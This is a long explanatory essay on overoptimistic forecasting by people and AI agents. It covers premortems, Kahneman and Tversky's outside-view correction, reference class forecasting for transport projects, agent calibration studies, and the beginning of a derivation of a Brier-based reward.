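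Neither experiment shows that the lower confidence was more accurate, because nobody knew how likely the plans were to succeed. Psychologists have repeatedly found that imagining or explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, so imagining failure could lower confidence in a good plan as easily as in a bad one.

The evidence that premortems help people find risks is somewhat better. Collins describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. Experts who did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also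 better at identifying the surprises that its planners had missed.

Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, reports a similar result from a 2009 experiment with 111 auditors, in which premortems produced more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming. EFCOG, an association of contractors to the US Department of Energy, also favoured the method after a field review of 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. As in the experiment, EFCOG judged the premortems by the risks they uncovered rather than by forecast accuracy.

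People who identify a risk don't always act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams at the start of a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure. Many of these concerned games that were too complex, but few teams simplified their designs.

A premortem can also encourage excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, most clearly in comparison with imagining success. But people who imagined failing were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than the others to improve their results.

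This resembles how the students Buehler and colleagues studied explained their past delays. It makes the list less useful for improving the plan, but not necessarily for forecasting, since bad luck lowers the chance of success as surely as laziness does.

### Why pessimistic scenarios may not change a forecast

When people predict their own finishing times, imagining trouble may have no effect. In five experiments published in 2000 by Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues, including Buehler and Griffin, people described a pessimistic scenario for a task, either alone or together with an optimistic one, before predicting when they would finish. The pessimistic scenarios changed neither the predictions nor their accuracy. People rated these scenarios less plausible than the optimistic ones, but that does not fully explain the result, because they also disregarded plausible pessimistic scenarios. They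 did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting someone else's finishing time.

That last result may explain part of the conflict with the premortem experiments. The flu plan and the password plan were other people's, so the students had less reason to dismiss bad news about them. This can't explain the whole conflict, because Gandhi and colleagues found lower confidence even when people were pursuing their own goals. People may also resist a failure that might happen but accept one they have to treat as certain, or confidence ratings may be easier to change than predicted finishing dates. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning people to do a premortem on their own task, then comparing their predicted and actual finishing times.

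Looking for more risks can make forecasts worse. In four experiments Jørgensen reported in 2010, software professionals who did more work to identify risks gave more optimistic effort estimates or were more confident in them. One explanation Jørgensen considers is that people judge a project's risk by how easily risks come to mind. Someone who easily names three risks but struggles to find a tenth may conclude that there is little left to worry about. Another explanation is an illusion of control, in which people feel they have dealt with a risk once they have named it.

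Both explanations are reasons not to judge a premortem by the length of its list. If the method produces 30 percent more reasons but the last few are hard to think of, the forecast could become more optimistic. Veinott and colleagues' students regained confidence after they suggested solutions, which could also reflect an illusion of control or could be a reasonable response to a better plan.

### Asking an agent to find bugs

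The closest test on agents is the bug-finding prompt in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Under the standard prompt, a model reviewed a finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. Under the bug-finding prompt, its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and it had to explore the code and report any flaws it found before giving an estimate.

| Model | Prompt | Average estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
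|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Standard | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | Find bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeeded) | Standard | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | Find bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeeded) | Standard | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | Find bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The prompt improved calibration for all three models, but they remained 20 to 40 points too optimistic. Their Brier scores were still worse than if each model had predicted its overall success rate for every task. The share of failed patches given an estimate of 70 percent or more fell from 72 to 45 percent.

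In one task, the patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields in a library catalogue. The standard reviewer thought the one-line change looked sensible and gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced where the data went next, saw that a later function would leave out the new field, and estimated 25 percent. The patch failed. In another task, the bug-finding reviewer listed only minor concerns and lowered the estimate from 92 to 85 percent, but that patch also failed.

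Bug-finding cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23, because the reviewer took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7. Some of the improvement might come from the extra reading rather than the wording of the prompt. Kaddour and colleagues did not test a standard reviewer with the same number of steps, which would have separated the two effects.

### Lower estimates or better information

Since most of the patches failed, the prompt could have improved calibration just by making the models more negative. To check, Kaddour and colleagues calculated how much each estimate dropped from the standard review to the bug-finding one, then averaged the drops separately for successful and failed patches.

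| Model | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by almost the same amount on both kinds of patch, and its AUROC did not improve. The prompt seems to have made the estimates more pessimistic without making them better at telling the two kinds apart.

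For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failures than on successes, as expected if the search found real bugs. Their AUROC scores also rose, which would not have happened if every estimate had fallen by the same amount. But the differences are not statistically significant. If the prompt lowered Claude's estimates equally on successes and failures, chance would still produce a difference this large about one time in eleven. With 27 successful patches for Claude and 22 for Gemini, the study could easily have missed a real effect or exaggerated a small one.

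Claude's improved AUROC of 0.64 only equals its score from before the run, when there was no patch to inspect. GPT-5.2-Codex's pre-run estimates, at 0.62, distinguished successes from failures better than its estimates from either kind of review. For these two models, the more expensive review gave better-calibrated estimates but did not distinguish successes from failures any better than asking beforehand.

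If GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates only needed lowering, a formula could do it with less computation. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the standard estimates and report an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. They mention no separate tasks for testing the formula, so they may have fitted and scored it on the same 100 tasks, which would make the ECE misleadingly low.

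The standard estimates barely distinguished successes from failures, so a fitted curve would move most of them close to 35 percent, the overall success rate. On 100 new tasks of the same kind, chance alone would typically shift the success rate by about 5 points, so the error would probably be larger than 0.01 but far below 0.30. The comparison supports recalibration for this model, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones. If the agent moved to easier work and succeeded 60 percent of the time, the same formula would make its estimates much too low.

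The bug-finding prompt needs no past results, which helps someone starting unfamiliar work. Someone who has past results could also use them to recalibrate Claude's bug-finding estimates, which would correct most of the remaining optimism and keep whatever the search had revealed. Kaddour and colleagues do not report combining the two methods.

### Premortems before an agent's run

A reviewer searching for bugs can find a specific fault in a finished patch, whereas an agent doing a premortem has only a plan and must imagine what went wrong. The prompt also asked the model to look for problems without telling it that the patch had failed, and Mitchell and colleagues' experiment found that certainty about the outcome mattered. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how a premortem would change an agent's estimates before a run.

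No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether imagining failure in advance reduces AI agents' optimism. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a premortem among its prompts, but its questions are about world events. *InvThink* (2025) has models think through possible harms before answering, but it measures how harmful the answers are, not how well the models forecast.

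*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether models can name the right risks in advance. It tests whether models can predict the cruxes of their forecasts, defined as questions on which repeated forecasts of the same event disagree and whose answers could change the conclusion. For each of 59 college basketball games, GPT-5.4-nano wrote nine forecasts from a set of scouting reports. It also read all the reports and listed the cruxes it expected. The researchers then grouped equivalent cruxes and counted how many groups contained both predicted and actual ones.

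Only 13.4 percent of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with the 39.2 percent that would have if the labels "predicted" and "actual" had been shuffled at random. Before one game, for example, the model expected free throws to be a crux, but its forecasts disagreed about things like how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. The predicted cruxes were also vaguer than the actual ones. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the gap narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but the overlap stayed at about 17 percent.

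In a second test, on 15 world events, the overlap was 39.9 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for shuffled labels. This test was less fair to the predicting model because it did not have the web pages that the forecasts drew on.

These results are discouraging for premortems, which depend on naming the right problems. But a crux here is a point on which forecasts differ, so a risk that every forecast overlooks would never be one. The study also counted trivial and decisive cruxes equally, and most of the models were small. Reber and colleagues included a premortem among their prompts, but they pooled answers across prompts, so the premortem's own effect is unknown.

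Researchers have had more success using imagined failures to improve agents' plans. In a test reported in *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to work through a set of checks for possible failures before writing a plan. Across 100 tasks, its plans contained 1.48 fewer failures on average (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.97). Irreversible failures fell by about a third, from 0.55 per plan to 0.37. In *PreFlect* (2026), a reviewer examines the agent's plan before execution, names at most two errors that would ruin the task, and revises the plan to avoid them.

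The order of the steps may matter for agents as it does in Klein's sessions, where people write their reasons before hearing anyone else's. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent predicts what a proposed action will achieve, lists the ways that prediction could be wrong, and only then looks for evidence. The paper separates listing from checking because models that do both at once tend to raise only concerns that look easy to resolve. An agent that chose its premortem risks this way could dismiss each one and end up more confident, like Jørgensen's software professionals.

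Hindsight is also a danger when developers use past failures to teach agents what to look for. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) turns failed runs into short warnings about what an action will lead to. Its instructions limit the warnings to trouble the agent could have anticipated at that step, and exclude failures that the agent's actions did not cause. Without such limits, the warnings would contain information that an agent facing a new task could not have.

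To test premortems directly, researchers could randomly assign agents to four groups and ask them for success estimates before a run. The first group would only give an estimate. Before estimating, the second would read that the run had failed and explain why, the third would explain an imagined success, and the fourth would write a neutral description of the task at similar length. Comparing the first and fourth groups would show whether extra thinking alone changes the estimates. The agents doing the work should not see any of this, since a list of risks might improve the run and change the outcome being estimated.

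The researchers should then compare how far the estimates fell on successes and on failures, as Kaddour and colleagues did. They should also compare the premortem with recalibrated ordinary estimates on new tasks. Time forecasts would be worth collecting too, because an agent that has just explained an imagined failure may expect the run to take longer, and recent agents already tend to overestimate how long runs take.

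## Starting from the results of similar tasks

A premortem helps only if people or agents name the right problems in advance. The outside view avoids this difficulty because the forecaster starts from the base rate and then adjusts it for the details of the new task. The hard part is deciding how much to adjust.

### Kahneman and Tversky's correction

Kahneman and Tversky argue that people usually adjust too far, because they match the prediction to their impression. An editor who thinks only one novel in twenty was more impressive will probably predict sales in the top 5 percent, even though book sales are hard to predict. Their 1977 report sets out a correction in five steps:

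1. Choose a reference class of past cases whose results the forecaster knows or can estimate.
2. Find the average result in that class and how widely the results vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the new case.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict results, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and move it further the less predictable the results are.

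The last step uses the formula

corrected estimate = class average + w × (intuitive estimate − class average)

where w is the predictive weight from step 4. Suppose an agent has succeeded on 35 percent of similar tasks and estimates an 80 percent chance of success on a new one. If w is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 35 + 0.2 × 45, or 44 percent. If the agent's estimates predicted nothing, w would be 0 and the best forecast for every task would be 35 percent.

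Kahneman and Tversky define the weight w as the correlation between past predictions and results. If a forecaster has no record, they suggest roughly estimating w from how often the forecaster could tell which of two cases will turn out better. A publisher who would be right about 80 percent of pairs of books gets a weight of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. If books of this type sell 4,000 copies on average and the publisher's intuitive estimate is 12,000, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800.

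An agent's AUROC measures almost the same thing for pairs of one success and one failure. An AUROC of 0.6 gives the weight of 0.2 used above, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored close to 0.6 in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The substitute is even rougher when tasks can only succeed or fail, so a developer with enough records should fit the weight to them directly.

The formula corrects estimates that are too extreme, but it only partly corrects estimates that are too high on average. With a weight of 0.2, it would lower GPT-5.2-Codex's average review estimate from 73 percent to about 43 percent, which is 8 points above the agent's success rate of 35 percent. For this agent, an estimate of 80 percent is only slightly above average, so it is weak evidence that a task is easier than usual. Measuring the estimate against the agent's average gives 35 + 0.2 × (80 − 73), or about 36 percent.

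Forecasters can use the same reasoning to set ranges. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, where r is the correlation between predictions and results. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8 percent, which many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found surprising. The agent with the best token forecasts in Bai and colleagues' study had about the same correlation between forecast and actual use, so even its ranges should have been nearly as wide as the spread of token use across all the tasks.

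An expert might object that the corrected forecasts almost never predict an exceptional result. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but point out that a fallible forecaster can't identify a few exceptional cases without wrongly calling many others exceptional. They thought their methods were feasible because they had used them, but they had not tested them systematically.

### Students who applied their own record

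The tutorial study by Buehler and colleagues tested a less mathematical way of using past results. Students' forecasts barely changed when they only described their record, but the average bias disappeared when they applied it to the tutorial before forecasting. They worked out the date they would finish if they were as close to the deadline as usual, then drew on their past experience to describe a plausible way this could happen.

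| | Not asked about the past first | Described their record | Applied their record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Finished by predicted date | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Correlation of predicted and actual days | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Applying the record also doubled the share of students who finished by their predicted date. But individual forecasts were no more accurate, because some were now too long instead of too short, and their correlation with actual completion times was not significantly higher. Adding a day and a half to everyone's forecast might have worked as well.

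The students forecast finishing about four days before the deadline, although they usually finished one day before it, so they were not simply copying their record. Their forecasts also did not correlate significantly with their usual finishing times. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have persuaded students that something unforeseen would probably delay them, or may only have prompted them to add a margin.

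The exercise also made students imagine a less optimistic outcome, so the scenario, rather than the record, might have changed their predictions. Buehler and colleagues could not rule this out, since no group wrote a scenario without considering the past. The later experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues make this explanation less likely, because pessimistic scenarios alone did not change people's predictions in those experiments.

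Part of the problem may have been that the students used their usual finishing times, which were a poor guide to the tutorial (r = 0.19). A record of how far they had overrun their own predictions might have been more useful. Friesdorf (2019) takes this approach in a doctoral thesis, asking people to recall how their past completion times compared with their predictions.

Kahneman and Tversky had suggested something similar for costs. The costs of two development projects in different technologies may be hard to compare, but the percentages by which they went over budget are easier to compare. Asking about the percentage also draws attention to how realistic such plans usually are, and away from what is special about the new plan.

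### Official uplifts for large projects

Flyvbjerg turned this idea into reference class forecasting, a method for public works. The planner chooses a class of finished projects, finds how far each exceeded its budget, and raises the new estimate by a percentage taken from the distribution of those overruns. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, Glenting and Rønnest, 2004) set out the method for the British Department for Transport. The Treasury had already concluded that project appraisers were systematically too optimistic and should adjust their figures using data from similar projects.

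The 2004 guidance lists these percentages, or uplifts, for the cost of building:

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

If a railway is estimated to cost £100 million, a budget of £140 million should be enough half the time, because half of comparable projects cost no more than 40 percent above their estimates. A budget of £157 million should be enough four times in five. The choice depends on how much risk the funder will accept. A government that adds 40 percent to the estimate for every such project will probably still overspend in total, because a few very large overruns raise the average above the median, as they did for the commuter's drives.

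An early application was to Line 2, a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies, for a total of about £320 million. In October 2004, the engineering firm Ove Arup and Partners Scotland reviewed the business case using the new uplifts. It estimated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The reviewers thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the point of a decision to build, and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

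The tramway opened in May 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices. The finished route combined part of Line 2 with part of another planned line, so its cost isn't a clean test of the forecast. One overrun also wouldn't refute the method, since one in five projects should exceed a budget that has an 80 percent chance of being enough.

The example also shows how easily a planner could misapply an uplift. Ove Arup applied the 57 percent uplift to the £255 million, which excluded contingency. Applying it to the full £320 million would have counted the contingency twice and given a budget of about £500 million. In a note on rail projects, the Department for Transport points out that its measure of optimism bias compares final costs with estimates that exclude contingency, so a bias of 20 percent does not mean that planners set aside 20 percent too little.

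*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a later British government report, added more than 6,500 projects from Britain and abroad to the evidence, according to a peer review published by the Department for Transport. It compared final results with estimates made at different stages of approval, which addresses the problem the Edinburgh reviewers raised, and it covered delays and shortfalls in benefits as well as costs.

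Unlike remedies that target a particular bias, reference class forecasting does not require knowing why past projects overran. Some estimates were honest mistakes, some were deliberately low bids, and some happened to be low and won their projects approval as a result. An uplift based on the finished projects' overruns corrects for all of these, as long as the next project has gone through a similar process.

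Researchers disagree about how well reference class forecasting works. Batselier and Vanhoucke (*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, 2016) compared it with common alternatives on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. Themsen (*The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, 2019) criticises it as inaccurate. Park (*Curbing Cost Overruns in Infrastructure Investment*, 2021) asks whether it has been as successful as its supporters promised.

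A method could do well when researchers test it on finished projects but disappoint when governments use it. Planners who know that officials will add 40 percent could trim their estimates first, and contractors who know that the budget contains a margin could find ways to spend it. Either reaction would make past overruns a poor guide to new ones, and a test on past data would not reveal the problem.

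### Asking a model for a base rate

A user can bring past results into an agent's forecast by asking the agent to think of a base rate, showing it its actual record, or adjusting its estimate afterwards. An agent that has to think of a base rate may get it wrong. If it overestimates how often agents like itself succeed, starting from that figure will do little to reduce its optimism. An agent that sees its record has the right figure, but it may decide that the new task is different, as the students did. Adjusting the estimate afterwards doesn't depend on how the agent reacts to the record.

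*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, by Philipp Schoenegger and three colleagues, reports the largest test of asking for a base rate. They compared 38 prompts on 100 questions about world events, such as whether Ukraine would regain Crimea before the end of 2024. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 added or changed an instruction.

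The table shows how seven of the prompts changed the Brier score. Negative changes are improvements. The p-values are adjusted for the number of prompts tested.

| Prompt | Instruction | Change, main analysis | p | Change, simpler analysis | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Say how many of 100 similar cases would have this outcome | −0.014 | 0.13 | −0.019 | 0.02 |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events happened, then adjust | −0.011 | 0.25 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
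| Several reference classes | Combine the base rates of different classes | −0.004 | 0.57 | −0.009 | 0.23 |
| Premortem | Explain an imagined success and an imagined failure | −0.008 | 0.40 | −0.013 | 0.09 |
| Split by time | Estimate each period before the deadline, then combine | −0.008 | 0.40 | −0.013 | 0.21 |
| Split by event | Estimate each contributing event, then combine | +0.007 | 0.47 | +0.002 | 0.82 |
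| Overconfidence warning | Be wary of overconfidence and consider the uncertainties | 0.000 | 1.00 | −0.004 | 0.36 |

Two of the base-rate prompts produced significant gains in the simpler analysis but not in the main one. The main analysis is more trustworthy because the simpler one treats every forecast as independent, even though the four models answered the same questions. Schoenegger and colleagues report a final p-value of 0.77 for both prompts in the main analysis, but they seem to have corrected for multiple tests twice. The table gives the p-values after one correction, and they are still not significant.

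The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25, so an improvement of 0.014 would be worth having. The instruction also takes almost no effort to add. But the experiment provides only weak evidence that it helps.

A more elaborate version of the same idea made forecasts less accurate. The "Bayesian reasoning" prompt told models to start from a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information. It raised the Brier score by 0.030, a significant increase in both analyses. Forecasts under this prompt were on average 20 points away from 50 percent, compared with 13 under the control prompt. The models may have treated weak or overlapping evidence as several strong reasons to change their forecasts.

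The overconfidence warning had almost no effect. The average forecast was 46 percent with it and 45 percent without, and the forecasts were no closer to 50 percent. The premortem prompt did not lower the forecasts either, perhaps because it called for imagining a success as well as a failure.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Asking for a base rate together with step-by-step reasoning made no difference in the main analysis, and asking for a base rate and a frequency improved the score by only 0.004. None of the 18 new prompts was significantly better than the control, and one written by experienced human forecasters was significantly worse.

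These results don't transfer directly to agents. The models date from 2024 and were forecasting world events, not their own success. Their forecasts were also spread around 50 percent, so they lacked the consistent optimism that a base rate might correct in an agent. The prompts could therefore help agents more than they helped these models. They could also help less, because a model may estimate how often governments fall more accurately than how often it can repair an unfamiliar program, and an agent's estimates of its own base rates could be inflated too.

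Newer models seem to gain more from information than from advice on how to think. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from prediction markets. Tools for searching dated news and running calculations improved the Brier scores of all 12. Giving each model a notebook to record its beliefs and evidence between forecasts reduced research costs but improved the scores of only six. The study did not isolate how much of the improvement came from base rates.

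### Showing an agent its own results

Barkan and colleagues gave models direct experience of their own successes and failures. In their contract experiment, each model received nine offers in a row, with $1 to gain or lose on each. If the model accepted an offer, it learned whether its program had passed. The model could still see the earlier offers, programs and results when it considered the next offer.

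The researchers arranged the offers so that each model could complete half of them. They drew on 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A sequence of nine offers has 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and every model went through one sequence of each pattern. A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could complete would average 50 cents per offer.

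Every model was still overconfident at the ninth offer, with an average estimate above 50 percent, but some made much better decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became only somewhat less confident, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's estimates and decisions hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnet models.

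Most models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and several smaller models became worse. The extra profit came mainly from declining more offers. Declining more can raise profit even if a model gets no better at telling the tasks apart, provided that it already ranks them better than chance. Suppose a model accepts 90 percent of the tasks it can solve and 80 percent of those it cannot, and earns an average of 5 cents per offer. If it then raises its threshold and accepts 65 percent of the solvable tasks and 35 percent of the others, it earns 15 cents per offer, even if its estimates rank the tasks exactly as before.

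The continued overconfidence may be partly reasonable, because eight results are not many. A forecaster might start out expecting to solve 75 percent of tasks and give that expectation as much weight as 20 past results. After four successes in eight attempts, the forecaster should expect to solve (15 + 4)/(20 + 8), or 68 percent. A model that declined offers had even less to learn from, because it never found out whether it would have succeeded. Estimates that barely moved are harder to justify.

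The experiment also can't show what effect the results would have had without encouragement. For all nine offers, the same prompt told models to remember their failures and treat them as a sign of overconfidence. Because the prompt stayed the same, it can't by itself explain why behaviour changed between the first offer and the last, but it may have helped the models use the results they saw.

A summary might work better than a series of separate results. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Fang, Zhao and Cheng try to improve calibration by adding a summary of past successes and failures to the prompt. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, models simply repeated a base rate when the scenario stated one. An agent that did this with its own record would lose its optimism, but it would also give every task the same estimate, losing any ability it had to tell tasks apart.

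The record also has to be accurate, unlike the self-graded memories in Asadolahi and colleagues' study.

### Adjusting the estimate from outside

A program can instead recalibrate the agent's estimates before anyone uses them, so the agent doesn't have to find the record persuasive or even see it. Recalibration appeared to help GPT-5.2-Codex far more than the bug-finding prompt did, although the comparison may overstate the difference.

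Recalibration includes a version of Kahneman and Tversky's correction, but it uses the data to calculate both the agent's usual optimism and how much weight to give its estimates. This avoids leaving an agent like GPT-5.2-Codex 8 points too confident. However, if the agent overlooks a missing file that makes a task impossible, the formula will treat that task like any other with the same estimate.

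For time and tokens, a developer could borrow the British method and record the ratio of actual to forecast use. Suppose half of an agent's past runs used at most 1.5 times the forecast tokens, and 80 percent used at most 3 times. If the agent forecasts 200,000 tokens for a new run, a budget of 300,000 should be enough half the time, and a budget of 600,000 should be enough 80 percent of the time. The same calculation would shorten the time forecasts of an agent that usually finishes early.

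Developers can combine these approaches, but they risk correcting the same optimism twice. If a developer fits a formula to an agent's ordinary estimates and then starts showing the agent its record, the agent may lower its estimates, for example from 73 percent to 45 percent, and the formula will lower them again. The developer then needs to fit a new formula to estimates the agent made while it could see the record.

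### Which past tasks count as similar

All these methods depend on the choice of reference class. Kahneman and Tversky describe the trade-off for a publisher forecasting a book's sales. Hardcover novels as a whole provide plenty of data, but they may have little in common with the new book. Books by the same author are a more natural comparison, but there may be too few to show the full range of possible sales. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.

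The same trade-off applies to an agent. Suppose it has succeeded at 35 of 100 programming tasks overall, and 6 of 10 in the code base it is about to work on. The overall rate is fairly precise, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 26 to 45 percent. The interval for the code base runs from about 31 to 83 percent, so the apparent advantage could easily be luck. One compromise is to count the overall record as 20 extra tasks in the code base, 7 of them successful. The combined rate is then 13 out of 30, or 43 percent. As the agent attempts more tasks in the code base, its results there will count for more.

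The reference class depends on the agent as well as the task. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2 usually solved one task that Qwen3.5-9B never solved, so pooling their results would give a base rate that suited neither. Past results can also be misleading when an agent gets a new model version, new tools, different instructions or a larger budget.

Barkan and colleagues ran into this problem when GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after they had sorted their tasks into solvable and unsolvable. They had to check the new models' results on these tasks and replace any that no longer belonged in the same group. A forecaster who skipped this check could be too pessimistic. Suppose the old model succeeded 35 percent of the time and the new one succeeds 60 percent of the time. If an intuitive estimate of 80 percent gets a weight of 0.2 and the base rate gets the remaining 0.8, the corrected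 forecast should be 64 percent, but the old base rate would bring it down to 44 percent.

Kahneman and Tversky faced a similar difficulty with long-term forecasts, for which no past results are directly relevant. They suggested starting from present results and adjusting for the expected trend. A developer could likewise raise an older model's success rate by the new model's improvement on public benchmarks, but that improvement may not carry over to the developer's own tasks.

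Developers have a better option, because they can restore the files to their earlier state and run the new model on the same 50 tasks. This gives them a fresh base rate before they assign it any new work. A builder can't rebuild last year's kitchens to see how long a new crew would take. Ye and colleagues designed Forecast-Dojo for this kind of repetition. It can reset each forecast to its original date, so a later model gets the same question with the same news available.

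An agent can also attempt the same task many times, which separates the task's difficulty from luck. An agent without a memory starts afresh each time, whereas a person who writes a thesis twice has learned from the first attempt. However, it takes a fair number of attempts to estimate the success rate well. An agent that fails all five attempts could still have a success rate as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 32 failures in a row, the upper limit is about 9 percent.

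Repeating a task to forecast an agent's success is most useful for recurring work, such as converting a new batch of files every week. For a one-off task, the repeated attempts may take more effort than the forecast justifies, and once an attempt has passed a reliable check, no forecast is needed. Without such a check, repeated attempts show only how often the agent produces something that looks right. Any mistake in the instructions also affects every attempt, so ten similar answers are not ten independent signs of success.

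An agent's success rate on old tasks can overstate how well it will do on new ones. If the solutions to the old tasks are public, a new model may have seen them in training. People also tend to give better agents harder jobs. An agent that completes 80 percent of last year's tasks might complete only half of this year's, so the developer should keep adding recent tasks to the reference class and removing old ones.

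## Feedback and training on outcomes

Recalibration corrects an estimate but leaves the forecaster as overconfident as before. The alternative is to improve the forecaster. People can learn from the results of their past work, and developers can train an agent on the results of its own.

### What people learn from feedback

People forecast better when they are told a measured time just beforehand. In Roy and colleagues' experiments on correcting memory, this helped students who learned how long they themselves had taken to count paper or write an essay. It also helped people in places such as fast food restaurants who learned other people's average times.

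Learning how far to trust an estimate seems to be harder. Gruschke and Jørgensen (2008), in *The Role of Outcome Feedback in Improving the Uncertainty Assessment*, studied five student programmers, who completed 14 to 18 small tasks each, and ten professionals, who completed five larger ones. Before each task, the programmers estimated their working time and gave the probability that the actual time would fall within 10 percent of that estimate, and within two wider ranges. They learned the actual time as soon as they finished. The table shows the results for the 10 percent range.

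| | Average confidence | Actual time within range |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first five tasks | 50% | 16% |
| Students, last five tasks | 43% | 8% |
| Professionals, first three tasks | 56% | 7% |
| Professionals, last two tasks | 62% | 35% |

The professionals' overconfidence shrank, but only because their estimates improved as they got to know the software. Their average error fell from 74 to 28 percent, while their confidence rose slightly. Gruschke and Jørgensen judged that three of the five students had learned from the feedback, but perhaps only one of the ten professionals had. That developer's confidence in one of the wider ranges fell from 75 to 50 percent, closer to his actual hit rate of 40 percent.

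This error is overprecision, not the planning fallacy. None of the students was strongly optimistic about working time, although eight of the ten professionals typically underestimated it.

Some of the students also discounted the feedback. They usually counted a task that finished five minutes outside the range as a hit, and they often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions, much as Buehler and colleagues' students explained away their delays. The programmers who improved or were realistic by the end mostly used an explicit rule, such as matching their confidence to how often they had been right so far. Fifteen people are too few to show whether the rule helped or whether better forecasters were more likely to use one. Applying the rule mechanically would have improved the students' estimates on average, but not those of the professionals, who had at most four earlier results and were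 still getting better at the work.

Most workplaces offer worse feedback than this. A large project may end months after the forecast was made, and by then the client may have changed what the team has to build, so nobody can tell whether the original estimate was wrong. A developer who finishes two projects a year also has only ten results after five years. Even a perfectly calibrated developer who was 80 percent sure of each range would be right six times or fewer out of ten about one time in eight, so a score of six is weak evidence of overconfidence.

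Colleagues may even reward overconfidence. In earlier research that Gruschke and Jørgensen describe, managers rated a developer as more skilled when he gave overconfident ranges than when he gave realistic ones, and they kept that view after learning how overconfident the ranges were.

### Rewarding an honest estimate

An agent in training can attempt thousands of tasks, and a program can grade each attempt immediately. In reinforcement learning, the developer turns each result into a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Rewarding only success doesn't train the agent to make calibrated estimates, so the developer has to reward calibration too.

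Suppose an agent states a confidence c, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward for the estimate is

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

which is 1 minus the Brier score for a single task. If the true probability of success is p, the agent earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. Its average reward is therefore

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

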